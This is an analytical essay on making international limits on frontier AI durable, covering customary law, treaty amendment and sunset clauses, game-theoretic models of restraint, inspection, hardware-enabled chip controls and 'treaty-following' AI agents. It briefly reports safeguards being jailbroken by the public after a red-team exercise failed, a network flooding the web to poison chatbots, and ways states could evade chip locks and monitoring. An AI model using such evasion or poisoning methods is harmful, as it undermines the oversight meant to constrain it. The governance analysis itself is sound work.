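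The claim that precaution is a general principle of international law is probably the weakest step in the argument. Druzin and colleagues record much of the contrary evidence in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011, the law of the sea tribunal described only a "trend" towards customary status. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar who takes a strong view of precaution in environmental matters, argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment.

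They answer that states have since accepted precaution on a wide range of subjects. But much of their support comes from treaties on particular topics and from the courts of the European Union, whose law does not bind the United States or China. The climate opinion does not settle the matter either, because the Court listed precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, separately from the customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate. On that reading, precaution can make an existing duty stricter but cannot by itself create a duty to regulate AI.

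The argument would then rest mostly on the right to life, and here too the cases are less helpful than they look. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities should have known of a "real and immediate" risk to particular people. Druzin and colleagues reply that this test is too narrow for threats to society at large, and that later rulings on dangerous activities applied it less strictly. They seem to be right, but those rulings concerned rubbish tips and reservoirs, which nobody doubted could kill people living nearby, while experts dispute whether AI could cause extinction at all.

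They also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers expected from rising seas in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence. The best response is that people can see the sea rising and move away, whereas an AI system that escaped control might give no usable warning.

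Critics of AI regulation object that precaution ignores what regulation costs. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is not, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, and does not require states to weigh whether the goal is worth its cost. They add that Cass Sunstein, perhaps the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

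This reply is persuasive for licensing and safety testing, which let most AI development continue, but less so for a long ban on frontier AI. A ban could delay new medicines, so the right to life can also be an argument against it. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect life and health.

### Whether the duty reaches the leading AI states

Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints under it. That advantage mostly disappears for China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States is a party but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and neither country is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. Druzin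 and colleagues can reply that the right to life binds both states under customary law, but customary law does not itself create a court to hear complaints.

The argument has more practical force in Britain and France, which both have advanced AI companies and belong to the European human rights system. A resident of London could challenge the British government's failure to regulate, first in British courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The covenant would also be hard for a later government to leave. When North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it could not do so unless all the other parties agreed.

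Another question is whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad. States generally owe these duties to people within their jurisdiction, and the United States has long resisted applying the covenant outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people elsewhere. The United States has not ratified the treaty the court was interpreting.

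The dispute may not matter much for extinction, though, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill the allowing state's own people, to whom it plainly has duties. The limits of jurisdiction matter more for smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that harmed only foreigners, and for deciding who may bring a complaint.

### Whether a general duty can hold a specific limit in place

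Even if every step of the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to act carefully, and careful governments can choose different rules. One might cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations, while another might allow larger runs but require outside testing and a secure data centre. Both could claim to have met the duty, and a court would struggle to say that only the first had.

A treaty could make the duty more precise. The Court said in the climate opinion that current international standards, including non-binding ones, help determine what due diligence requires. If most states had accepted a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training runs, a state that left the treaty and allowed larger ones might have to explain why it was ignoring the standard. But it could reply that its own licensing system was just as safe. Judges would then have to compare two technical systems, which is much harder than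 checking whether a training run exceeded the cap.

The standard also changes with knowledge, which helps when a fixed cap becomes outdated. If better algorithms made a run of 10²⁵ operations dangerous, a government could not defend itself by saying the run was under the old cap. But the duty can weaken in the same way. If most experts came to think extinction was very unlikely, states could lawfully do less, without giving notice or amending anything. A government that wanted looser rules would have a reason to promote scientists who played down the danger.

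Druzin and colleagues describe their article as a first step that gives states a legal basis for responding to the risk, and they do not claim to have found a way to lock in a particular limit. On their argument, a new government would break international law if it repealed every control on frontier AI, but probably not if it replaced a ban with a serious licensing scheme.

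## The case for commitments that can be revised

Some researchers who want limits on frontier AI think it would be a mistake to aim for permanent ones, because a number fixed in a treaty doesn't change as people learn more, the way a duty of care does. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a dangerous system, so any cap is partly a guess, and a treaty that is very hard to change could keep a bad guess in force for decades.

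AI has already changed in a way that negotiators would not have planned for. A treaty written in 2023 would naturally have capped training, because most of a model's ability came from training. In 2024 OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which solve harder problems when they run for longer. A cap on training would not cover the computation used to run them. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if longer running times can make a model dangerous, governments may also have to monitor how people use finished models.

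A cap based on a guess could also be too strict. If researchers learned to build powerful systems safely, a cap that nobody could lift would needlessly hold back medicine and economic growth.

### Deciding when a limit should loosen

Past treaties give little guidance on when a limit has achieved its purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found no specific criteria for ending any of them altogether. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the parties have reached their goal.

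Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute, that some weaker states stay outside the agreement, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. A relaxation condition is any condition under which the cap rises, for instance from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations. A termination condition is one under which the agreement ends for good. Finke treats termination as a kind of relaxation, since a high enough cap is the same as no cap. He expects the cap to rise in gradual steps.

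A good relaxation condition would have four properties:

- Accuracy: it holds only if the risks really have fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it holds, from evidence that rival governments trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

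Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, based on what imagined signatories would want. These signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect large economic gains from it, some of which they would lose by keeping the cap too long. Sovereignty comes second because a government that feels trapped may cheat, and on Finke's assumptions little besides its reputation would stop it. The order could change if the United States' lead over China were longer than the current seven months or so.

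Finke then grades seven approaches:

| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
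| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body specifies | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high grade for accuracy. It covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with shocks such as mass unemployment, but it is hard to write into an agreement. The parties could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, but a government that weighed the risks differently might reject the estimate. They could instead ask whether researchers have solved particular problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output.

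A practical test can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had made the first result the condition for raising its cap, the cap would have gone up just before the public broke the safeguards.

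Some of the other grades seem too high. An absence of incidents gets "high" for verifiability, yet Finke concedes that it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. A few years without incidents under a cap are also weak evidence about what would happen without one.

Finke recommends combining several of these approaches. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose relaxation conditions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to agree to the conditions, so that the organisation could not impose ones that are too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

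One weakness is that the agreement is supposed to end by default after five years. A government that wanted to be rid of the cap could apparently reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests letting a subset of the signatories approve the next phase, which would help only if the United States and China could both accept being outvoted. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue if the parties fail to agree.

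### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke would also let a state withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one is due to take 12, so Finke chose the shorter period. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

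The MIRI draft requires 12 months to protect the states that stay, which need time to watch the departing state give up its chips. Finke's period is meant to protect the departing state from being overtaken, and it protects the others much less. A departing state could use the time to prepare a large training run, as it could with the six months in Miotti's draft, and the United States already has the data centres for one.

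A year's notice also carries a risk. If an outsider could be ready in four months, a member that gave notice the day the outsider began construction would still have to wait eight months after the outsider was ready. The MIRI draft relies on export controls and, as a last resort, force to stop the outsider, so its longer notice period makes sense only if those measures work.

If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. The treaty is a doubtful example because any party could end it, with two years' notice, once an initial term of about 14 years was over. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed.

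Finke also suggests that an outsider's sudden progress might release the signatories under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But the signatories could hardly call that progress unforeseen if they had set the notice period with it in mind.

### How a fixed cap wears out

Finke's recommendation covers only how the cap goes up. A cap can also loosen without anyone raising it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. "Effective compute" measures this as the number of operations that today's methods would need to produce the same model. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a training run at the cap has *g*ᵗ times its initial effective compute after *t* years.

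If efficiency triples every year, the same cap permits 3⁵ = 243 times the effective compute after five years. A company could then lawfully use 10²⁷ operations to build a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁹ operations with today's methods. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the factor is 6⁵ = 7,776.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues use threefold growth, from a 2024 analysis of historical trends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly twofold to sixfold growth a year, also from a 2024 study. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

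The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁷ operations. The last column shows how far the parties would have to lower the cap to keep effective compute at its starting level.

| Efficiency growth per year | Source of the rate | Effective compute after five years | Cap needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 32 times | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues; Barnett, low end | 243 times | 4 × 10²⁴ |
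| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | Barnett, high end | about 778 million times | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

These rates come from years when companies were also using much more compute, and a cap would stop that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that the benefit of both depends on scale. They were the switch to transformers, the design behind most current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If such gains mostly appear when training runs get bigger, efficiency would improve more slowly under a cap, and 243 could be much too high.

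A treaty could slow progress further by restricting research, as the MIRI draft does. But a single discovery could undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. AI systems that can do AI research might also speed up progress. Even at the lowest rate of progress in the table, a cap becomes 32 times looser in five years.

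The same progress weakens inspection. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which the draft bans training. That makes cheating impractical. But if efficiency tripled every year for five years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would need only about 4 × 10²¹, and the cluster could train it in three days. Inspectors would then have to find and watch much smaller clusters. Barnett thinks that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

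A cap that nobody amends can lose its effect as algorithms improve, even if every party obeys it. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, which seems right, since nobody can make researchers forget a method they have published. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap for it to stay effective.

### Changing a treaty without leaving it

Treaties with demanding obligations need some way to adjust them. Helfer argues in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that if compliance becomes too burdensome, states that can adjust a commitment may do so instead of breaking it. Some devices, such as withdrawal, reduce the risk only for the state that uses them, while others, such as amendment and expiry dates, generally reduce it for all parties.

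Under the default rules in Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and each has a right to hear about a proposed amendment and help negotiate it. Accepting an amendment usually takes another round of ratification, which can be slow. States agreed in 2016 to add a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the United States did not ratify the change until 2022. At threefold annual growth, a compute cap would become 729 times looser during a six-year delay like that one.

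Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some of the parties change a treaty among themselves, provided the treaty does not prohibit this and the change does not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. A group of states could probably use it to adopt a lower compute cap for themselves, but two states could not use it to allow each other a higher one, because the other parties are relying on their restraint.

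The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already covers. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notice, without further ratification. The original 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out by 1996.

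An AI treaty could use the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure for its compute cap. By ratifying the treaty, the parties would agree to be bound by later changes to the cap. Adjusting the cap would not help much if the danger moved to something the treaty did not cover, such as running finished models. Covering that would require an amendment, as adding refrigerant gases to the protocol did.

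A framework convention leaves even more to be decided later. Villalobos and Maas define it in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* as a treaty with broad initial duties that states make specific through later agreements, called protocols. It usually also creates standing bodies, such as a regular conference of the parties, to negotiate the protocols. States can sign before they agree on the difficult details. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 framework convention that contained no binding cuts.

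Finke thinks AI moves too fast for this sequence, and would put the cap in the first agreement and leave only the conditions for relaxing it until later. Villalobos and Maas favour a similar hybrid, with specific duties wherever states already agree. They warn that without such duties an AI convention could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions. Some states may also not join a later protocol, so a cap that depended on one might never bind the country that mattered most.

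Review conferences are a weaker device because they create an occasion to change a number without giving anyone the power to change it. The parties to the NPT and to the Biological Weapons Convention meet every five years to discuss how their treaties are working. As Scher and colleagues note, states have never amended the NPT, and they have strengthened the convention mainly through non-binding measures.

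A sunset clause ends a treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it, so they have to decide whether to keep it. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties extended it, but Russia announced before the extension ran out that it was suspending its participation, and the treaty has now expired. A sunset clause is a good way to remove a bad rule, but it can just as easily end a useful one when the parties have fallen out.

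### How the MIRI draft handles change

Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus. Its amendments take effect without a vote or ratification by the other members, who can only recommend amendments. The Vienna Convention permits this procedure, which would make amendment quick but would also let the United States and China rewrite everyone else's duties.

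The Council must also hold a review conference every three years after the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues think this may be too slow. At threefold annual growth, a cap would become 27 times looser between conferences.

Technical details, including the compute thresholds, can change faster. The Technical Body proposes changes, and any Council member can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

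Scher and colleagues say that the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The rule does prevent one government from raising the cap on its own, but it also lets one government block a reduction. Since a fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve, a president who wanted a weaker agreement could get one by vetoing each reduction, without having to propose anything.

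Another weakness in the draft is that the Technical Body may authorise training runs larger than the ban allows for purposes its head considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The Council can veto these exceptions, but the text does not clearly require it to approve them first. Companies would have an obvious reason to describe their next large model as medical research.

### Whether the limit can move only one way

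People who want limits that are hard to change can use much of this to argue against revision. Once a review date is public, companies know when to lobby. Finke accepts that the end of a fixed term would be a natural moment to influence governments, and that developers who expected the cap to expire would spend its last years preparing to scale up. Helfer adds that states have less reason to invest in a treaty if they think their partners will use its flexible provisions to avoid complying. A body with the discretion to lower a cap can usually raise it by the same procedure, perhaps after a new government has appointed different people.

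One answer is to make the cap easier to lower than to raise. The Technical Body could lower it by a simple decision, while raising it would require an amendment that every party ratified. The emergency power in the MIRI draft comes close to this, since it applies only when inaction poses a security risk, but it lasts just 30 days. With a lasting version, a single government could no longer veto the lowering of an outdated cap, and companies could not get the cap raised by winning over a few officials.

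A rule like this needs a clear way to tell tightening from loosening. That is easy when the only change is lowering the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶. It is harder if the Technical Body lowers the cap but also stops counting the later rounds of training, or replaces the cap with a test of what models can do. Drafters could allow the quick procedure only for changes to the number itself, but then the treaty would adapt slowly to new methods, and those methods may matter more than the number.

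The parties could also write the decline into the treaty, so that the cap falls to a third of its value each year unless they all agree to stop it. The limit would then tighten by default, and those who wanted a looser one would have to persuade all the others. But the schedule would also be a guess about how fast efficiency will improve. After five years, the cap would be almost eight times too strict if efficiency had only doubled each year, and 32 times too loose if it had grown sixfold each year.

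One-way adjustment deals fairly well with the worry about discretion, but it brings back the worry about bad rules. If the Technical Body lowered the cap because of a mistaken test result, one government could keep the mistake in force. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to give the body this power, or press the body never to use it. The treaty could let each reduction lapse after two or three years unless the parties confirmed it. That would remove mistaken reductions, but it would again give companies a date to focus their lobbying on.

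## The case that only interests, verification and hardware hold states to a deal

Rules for changing a cap matter only while governments still want a deal. Realist scholars of international relations think a deal's survival depends mostly on whether governments still want it. In their view, a state keeps a commitment as long as keeping it serves its interests better than breaking it, and it makes little difference whether the text is a treaty or a pledge. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that because American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, controls on AI work only while Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

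### When restraint pays

The argument can be stated precisely as a game in which two states choose each year whether to hold back on frontier AI or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

If the two sides played only once, both would race, because racing would give each side 5 instead of 3 if the other held back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other raced. Both would end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

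The result can change if they play year after year. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Suppose also that each values a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff this year. A government that always holds back gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A government that races gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, because the other side now races too:

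5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. More generally, if mutual restraint pays *R*, racing alone pays *T* and mutual racing pays *P*, restraint can last when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

If racing alone pays 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises to (9 − 3) / (9 − 1) = 0.75.

The fraction δ reflects both a government's patience and how likely it thinks the deal is to survive. Suppose a government values next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the deal will collapse whatever the government does, perhaps because the other country elects a leader who dislikes it. Its δ is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It would keep the deal if the payoff from racing alone were 5, but break it if that payoff were 9. Doubts about whether a deal will last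 can therefore make a government more likely to break it.

The calculation so far assumes that the other side responds after one year. If it takes *k* years to detect the violation and respond, the cheating state collects *T* throughout, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). The table shows the δ each government would need, assuming that payoffs build up evenly through the year.

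| Time until the other side responds | δ needed if racing alone pays 5 | δ needed if racing alone pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| One year | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two years | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Four years | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Governments can also make restraint more valuable. If the payoff from mutual restraint were 4 instead of 3, the threshold with a one-year delay and a temptation payoff of 5 would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives members the right to make and own AI chips, which is an incentive of this kind.

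The game assumes that the two states have identical, unchanging payoffs and that each will eventually discover any violation by the other. It also assumes that each state would carry out its threat to race forever, even though both would do better by forgiving the violation and starting again. Finally, it assumes that neither state knows when the game will end. If a treaty expired on a fixed date with no chance of renewal, both would race in the final year, so neither would have a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Even when δ is high enough, the formula shows only that restraint can last, because two states that expect each other to race will race at any δ.

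For frontier AI, the most doubtful assumption is that there will always be a next year in which to punish a violation. Suppose that a state could race for a year and gain a lead so large that its rival could never catch up or respond. It would compare the value of that lead with 3 / (1 − δ), the value of lasting restraint. At a δ of 0.9, restraint is worth 30. If the lead is worth 40, the state will race, and the threat of later punishment will not deter it because its rival will be unable to carry it out. To prevent this, the rival would have to stop the attempt before it succeeded, or the attempt would have to look risky enough to deter the state.

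### If the race could have a winner

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a race that ends this way. They set the value of a working deal at 1. A state that wins the race gets *W*, while losing and a catastrophe that ruins everyone both count as 0. If the chance of catastrophe in an open race is *d*, and the state that cheats first goes on to win with probability *p* when there is no catastrophe, the deal is stable when

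*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was at least 5 per cent. They assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that. With these numbers, a state should cheat only if cheating would give it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance below that, because the other side would start racing before the cheating state had built up much of a lead.

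When the condition holds, the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can give up and catch a rabbit alone, so each will hunt the stag only if they trust the other to stay. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also describes the competition over AI chips as a stag hunt, and argues that governments need institutions to build trust and settle disputes.

The conclusion is sensitive to the values assigned to winning and losing. If winning is worth 2, cheating becomes attractive at a 56 per cent chance of success. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than see AI destroy everyone. If losing is therefore worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold for cheating in their main example falls from 74 to 61 per cent.

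A state that is already far ahead may not want to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the deal. The weaker state could offer concessions to make up the difference. If the leader came to think catastrophe was 20 per cent likely rather than 10, its expected payoff from racing would fall to 0.96, and it would join without concessions.

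All of these values are judgements, and a new government can make different ones. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or who cares more about winning, could decide that a deal is no longer worth keeping even though neither the technology nor the treaty has changed.

### Detecting violations sooner

On this view, inspectors do more to hold states to a deal than the wording of its exit clause does. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for the ideal technical tools, many of which don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues take this approach in the MIRI draft, which gives inspectors continuous physical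 access to the chips until better monitoring technology is ready.

How quickly a violation must be detected depends on how close the competitors are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A violation that stayed hidden for half a year could therefore wipe out the American lead if China cheated, or roughly double it if the United States did.

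Some measures would be useful before states agree on any limit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and starting early to track where all AI chips are. Both would make it harder to hide a project later.

The repeated game also leaves out a weakness of verification. If states agree only to monitor each other's chips, every chip can still run a prohibited computation. Aarne and Petrie warn that if such a deal broke down, both sides could immediately use all their data centres for the training they had agreed to avoid. The resulting race might be faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal.

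### Putting data centres out of reach

States could reduce that danger by keeping the machines where neither side can use them alone. Suppose the United States and China agreed to put every data centre large enough for frontier training in third countries, such as Switzerland and Singapore, with inspectors from both sides. A new American government that wanted to race would have to seize the machines, persuade the hosts to hand them over, or build new ones at home. Building new ones would take months, so China would have some warning.

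Third-country custody would be difficult to set up because both countries already have large data centres at home and would have to empty them first. The host could also give in to pressure from one side. Trained models are files, so a state that had copied one home could keep using it there on fewer machines. Custody would probably work better for new capacity than for existing capacity.

Aarne and Petrie mention a milder version, in which governments spread the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. No country today has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A state that left the deal would keep its existing chips but would struggle to replace them.

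### Chips that need the other side's permission

Shared control could also be built into the chips themselves, wherever they are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can check what the chip is doing and block computations that break a rule. If someone tries to open the case, the device could permanently disable the chip, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

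In the simplest form of mutual control, each chip needs an operating licence that both sides must keep renewing. If China stopped renewing the licences of American chips, much of the American AI industry would shut down, and the United States could do the same to China. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use this power often, but having it would let a country that was falling behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower kind of control, in which only the start of a frontier training run needs cryptographic signatures from several parties.

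The chips could also enforce a common set of rules, such as a cap on training compute, and accept new rules only if all or most of the parties had signed them. A new government could announce that it was leaving the treaty, but its chips would still enforce the cap. A country able to make its own chips could avoid the rules by making ones without the controls, but that would take time, and the other parties could react.

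Neither side would trust a lock built by the other. Each device could instead have two control processors, one made by each bloc, and lock if their outputs disagree. But the technology is immature, and early versions may have to compromise on security. Huge numbers of chips without these controls also already exist, and governments would have to either register and inspect them or recall and modify them.

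Shared control creates some new ways for a deal to fail:

- A state might find a flaw that unlocked its own chips, and then refuse to sign the update that would fix it. Its rivals would still be obeying rules that it had escaped.
- If the rules expire unless everyone renews them, any signatory can threaten to shut down the whole industry. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter ones and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres.
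- The easiest one-way rule to build is one that lets limits loosen. If owners can refuse updates, they will install only those that allow them to do more. A compute cap needs to fall as algorithms improve, so this is the wrong direction.

Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a chip often can't detect whether a computation is dangerous, because the harm may depend on how someone uses the result.

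### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes instead to build the commitment into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It starts from the worry that governments will use agents for work such as espionage and military planning. An official who gets an unlawful order may refuse it, leak it or fear prosecution, but an agent loyal only to its government would have no such restraints. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

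The proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. Two or more states agree on a treaty that limits what their AI agents may do, and designate its text as the one the agents must follow.
2. Each state deploys agents that carry out its instructions except where this would breach the designated text.
3. Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, an agent checks whether any provision might prohibit it.
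4. If the answer is unclear, the agent compares plausible readings of the provision. It may also consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty.
5. The agent estimates how likely the action is to be a breach. If the risk is higher than the treaty accepts, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

For example, a treaty might prohibit agents from automating AI research. If a ministry told an agent to improve some software, and the agent discovered that the software was for training a new frontier model, the agent would have to stop.

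The agents could interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention, which are based on the treaty's text, context and purpose, and on how states have since applied it. But evidence of how states have applied a treaty is easy to fake. A pro-Russian network has published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. A government could use the same method to fabricate evidence that states have read the treaty its way. The treaty could prevent this by limiting agents to an authenticated set of documents.

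The states could instead write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal to apply them. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, so that agents had rulings to follow before a real dispute arose. This would keep people in charge of what the treaty means, which seems safer than leaving it to the agents. The article reports that AI-written arguments earned average to superior scores in a 2025 international law competition, though the judges found their substantive analysis weak. In other tests, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but didn't use that method in their own answers.

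An agent might also favour its own government. According to the article, states probably wouldn't deploy agents that ignored their interests when a text had several defensible readings. American and Chinese agents could then follow the same text and still behave differently.

### If a state leaves or switches agents

The article sets no rule on who may change the designated text and leaves withdrawal as an open question, though durability depends on both. If each government controls the settings of its own agents, a new president could order technicians to remove the treaty or substitute another text. The agents would then guard against rogue officials and accidental breaches, but not against a government that no longer wanted to comply.

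A stronger version would require the other parties to approve any change. The article suggests that agents could connect to a certified server that checks whether they still follow the treaty, and that certified models could be locked against changes. If China had to agree before the United States could alter its agents, the commitment would be much harder to reverse. But few governments would let a rival veto changes to the systems that run their ministries and armed forces.

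A further problem is that states can withdraw lawfully. During the notice period, an agent that reasons correctly about the law should still refuse to breach the treaty, which would stop a government from using that time to get ahead. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the treaty no longer binds the state, and an agent designed to avoid breaches has no reason to refuse. The parties could design the agents to follow the text whether or not it is still legally binding, but a state that had left the treaty would presumably replace those agents as soon as it could.

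Treaty-following agents would make it easier to check compliance with rules about what AI does, but a government may find it quite easy to replace them. It could use agents without the restriction in another department, hire a private company that has them, or run them in a hidden data centre. The article considers extending the duty to every agent that operates from a country's territory, but other states would still need to know which models were running there. Treaty-following agents therefore depend on the same inspections and chip controls as a compute cap.

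### What law adds to interests

An international lawyer could accept all of this and still object that the game assumes everyone already knows what counts as racing, which law helps to settle. In practice, a government might refuse one inspection, study how to defeat the chip controls, or run a large computation that it says isn't training. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model leaves out actions like these, which fall between compliance and racing. A treaty can define the prohibited conduct, specify who decides doubtful cases, and distinguish a late report from a serious breach. Without such rules, a state might treat an innocent act as cheating or let real cheating pass.

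Law can also coordinate the response to a violation. When a deal has many parties, each would prefer that the others bear the cost of sanctions, so a treaty can settle in advance who must act and how. It can also set a milder penalty than a permanent race, such as the extra monitoring in the MIRI draft. Shared chip control needs such rules most, because the power to shut down another country's industry could otherwise be used for blackmail.

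Notice periods also fit the theory. A state that gives a year's notice, and keeps complying during it, gives up most of the advantage of racing alone because its rivals know when to start racing. But a government that wants that advantage will cheat in secret instead, so the notice period works only alongside verification.

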